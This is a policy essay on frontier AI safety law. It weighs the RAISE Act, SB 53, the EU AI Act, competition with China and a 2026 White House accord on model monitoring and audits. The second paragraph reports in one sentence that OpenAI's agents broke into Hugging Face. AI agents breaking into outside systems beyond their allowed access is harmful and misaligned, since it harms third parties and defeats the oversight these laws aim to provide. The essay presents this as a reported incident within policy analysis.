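*New York’s RAISE Act* (2026), a critique of the bill by the law firm Burgher Gray, argues that controlled tests can't reproduce the behaviour of a model with millions of users. Developers would therefore keep careful records of tests that predict very little about catastrophes, which the firm calls "compliance theater". *More on SB 53* adds that if a company's internal safety reports can be used against it in court, its lawyers will write them defensively.

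Both criticisms are partly right. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so requiring a safety framework did not prevent the breach. One failure doesn't show that the law is useless, but nobody appears to have studied whether it has reduced incidents or improved safeguards. Such a study would be difficult after less than a year, with only a handful of companies to compare.

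Evidence from factories is more encouraging. From the late 1980s, 14 American states required manufacturing plants to write plans for reducing toxic pollution, usually without requiring them to carry the plans out. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more than the others, but she could detect the effect for only about six years. California can't measure catastrophic risk the way those states could measure pollution, in pounds, so a developer may find it easier to write an impressive plan without changing what it does.

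Some of the paperwork is useful even if a safety plan fails. Rinehart asks why a developer with working safeguards should keep test records for five years. One reason is that investigators may need them after an accident. He also sees a contradiction in requiring both an audit and a separate judgment that a release is reasonable. But the two requirements serve different purposes, because a compliance audit doesn't assess whether the plan was adequate.

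### Can the rules keep up?

Rinehart also argues that companies are already ahead of the law, because they increasingly rely on filters and monitoring outside the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the EU's rules for the most powerful AI apply to "models", not to the larger systems built around them. If more of an AI's ability comes from its tools or from running many agents together, a law that covers only the model could leave that ability unregulated. In Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, raises the familiar problem that compute thresholds can exclude smaller, risky models.

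The EU's AI Act shows how quickly legislation can become outdated. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no separate duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and legislators had to add those duties during negotiations.

State frontier AI laws should last longer than laws that prescribe specific tests, because they mostly let developers choose their own. That freedom also lets a company write a weak plan. A law could avoid some of this trade-off by letting an agency update detailed requirements, as the FRONTIER Act would. Under SB 53, by contrast, legislators have to approve any change to the definitions.

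A sunset clause, like the one in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. That would address the complaint that bad rules never go away, but a Congress that struggles to pass a law might also fail to renew a good one.

### Falling behind China

AP reports that Trump regards the AI industry as critical for global competition and that his allies argue American development has to keep accelerating. Tanya Nagrath of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, makes a similar argument about the EU's AI Act. The Act binds any company whose models reach users in the EU, and American companies are the leading suppliers. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (2026), Nagrath argues that compliance costs and possible fines could discourage American investment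 in AI and weaken the country's lead over China.

Her argument is a forecast. No study seems to isolate the effect of frontier safety rules on the race, and Europe's position is poor evidence because it had few frontier developers even before the act's duties for their models began in August 2025. A cost below 1% of revenue is unlikely to decide whether an American company stays ahead. Access to chips and electricity probably matters much more.

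Since August 2023, China has required companies to register many public chatbots and assess their security before offering them. Chinese developers therefore can't always release whatever they like. But these rules mainly concern political content, so they aren't evidence that safety rules are harmless.

The argument against safety rules is much stronger when a law would slow research. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its Chinese competitors and the government reviews every model for 30 days before release. If the company works on its next model during each review, every release comes 30 days late, but the delays don't accumulate. An indefinite pause could use up the whole lead, unless China agreed to pause as well. A rule requiring the company to protect its model weights might help it stay ahead, because a competitor that steals them gets the model without paying to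 train it.

### The White House accord

Trump prefers that companies police themselves. On 29 September 2026 he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
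- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

This is stricter on paper than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, neither of which requires an outside audit. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements. It also provides no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. A company that falsely claimed in public to have kept its promises might still face a deception claim, like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

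AI companies have a mixed record on earlier promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept commitments made during the Biden administration. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, although some companies may have had good security that they didn't describe publicly.

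The new accord is too recent to judge. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October. On 3 December officials met the companies and announced the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by the January date. If they keep to this schedule, they will have auditors a year before Illinois's compulsory audits begin, which is an advantage of a voluntary scheme.

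Voluntary schemes are harder for outsiders to check. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations called for publication of the administration's separate framework for reviewing models before release. They argued that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules.

The accord could also entrench incumbents, as its supporters expect regulation to do. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text suggests that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. If Congress did so without a size threshold, start-ups would have to follow standards written by six of their largest competitors.
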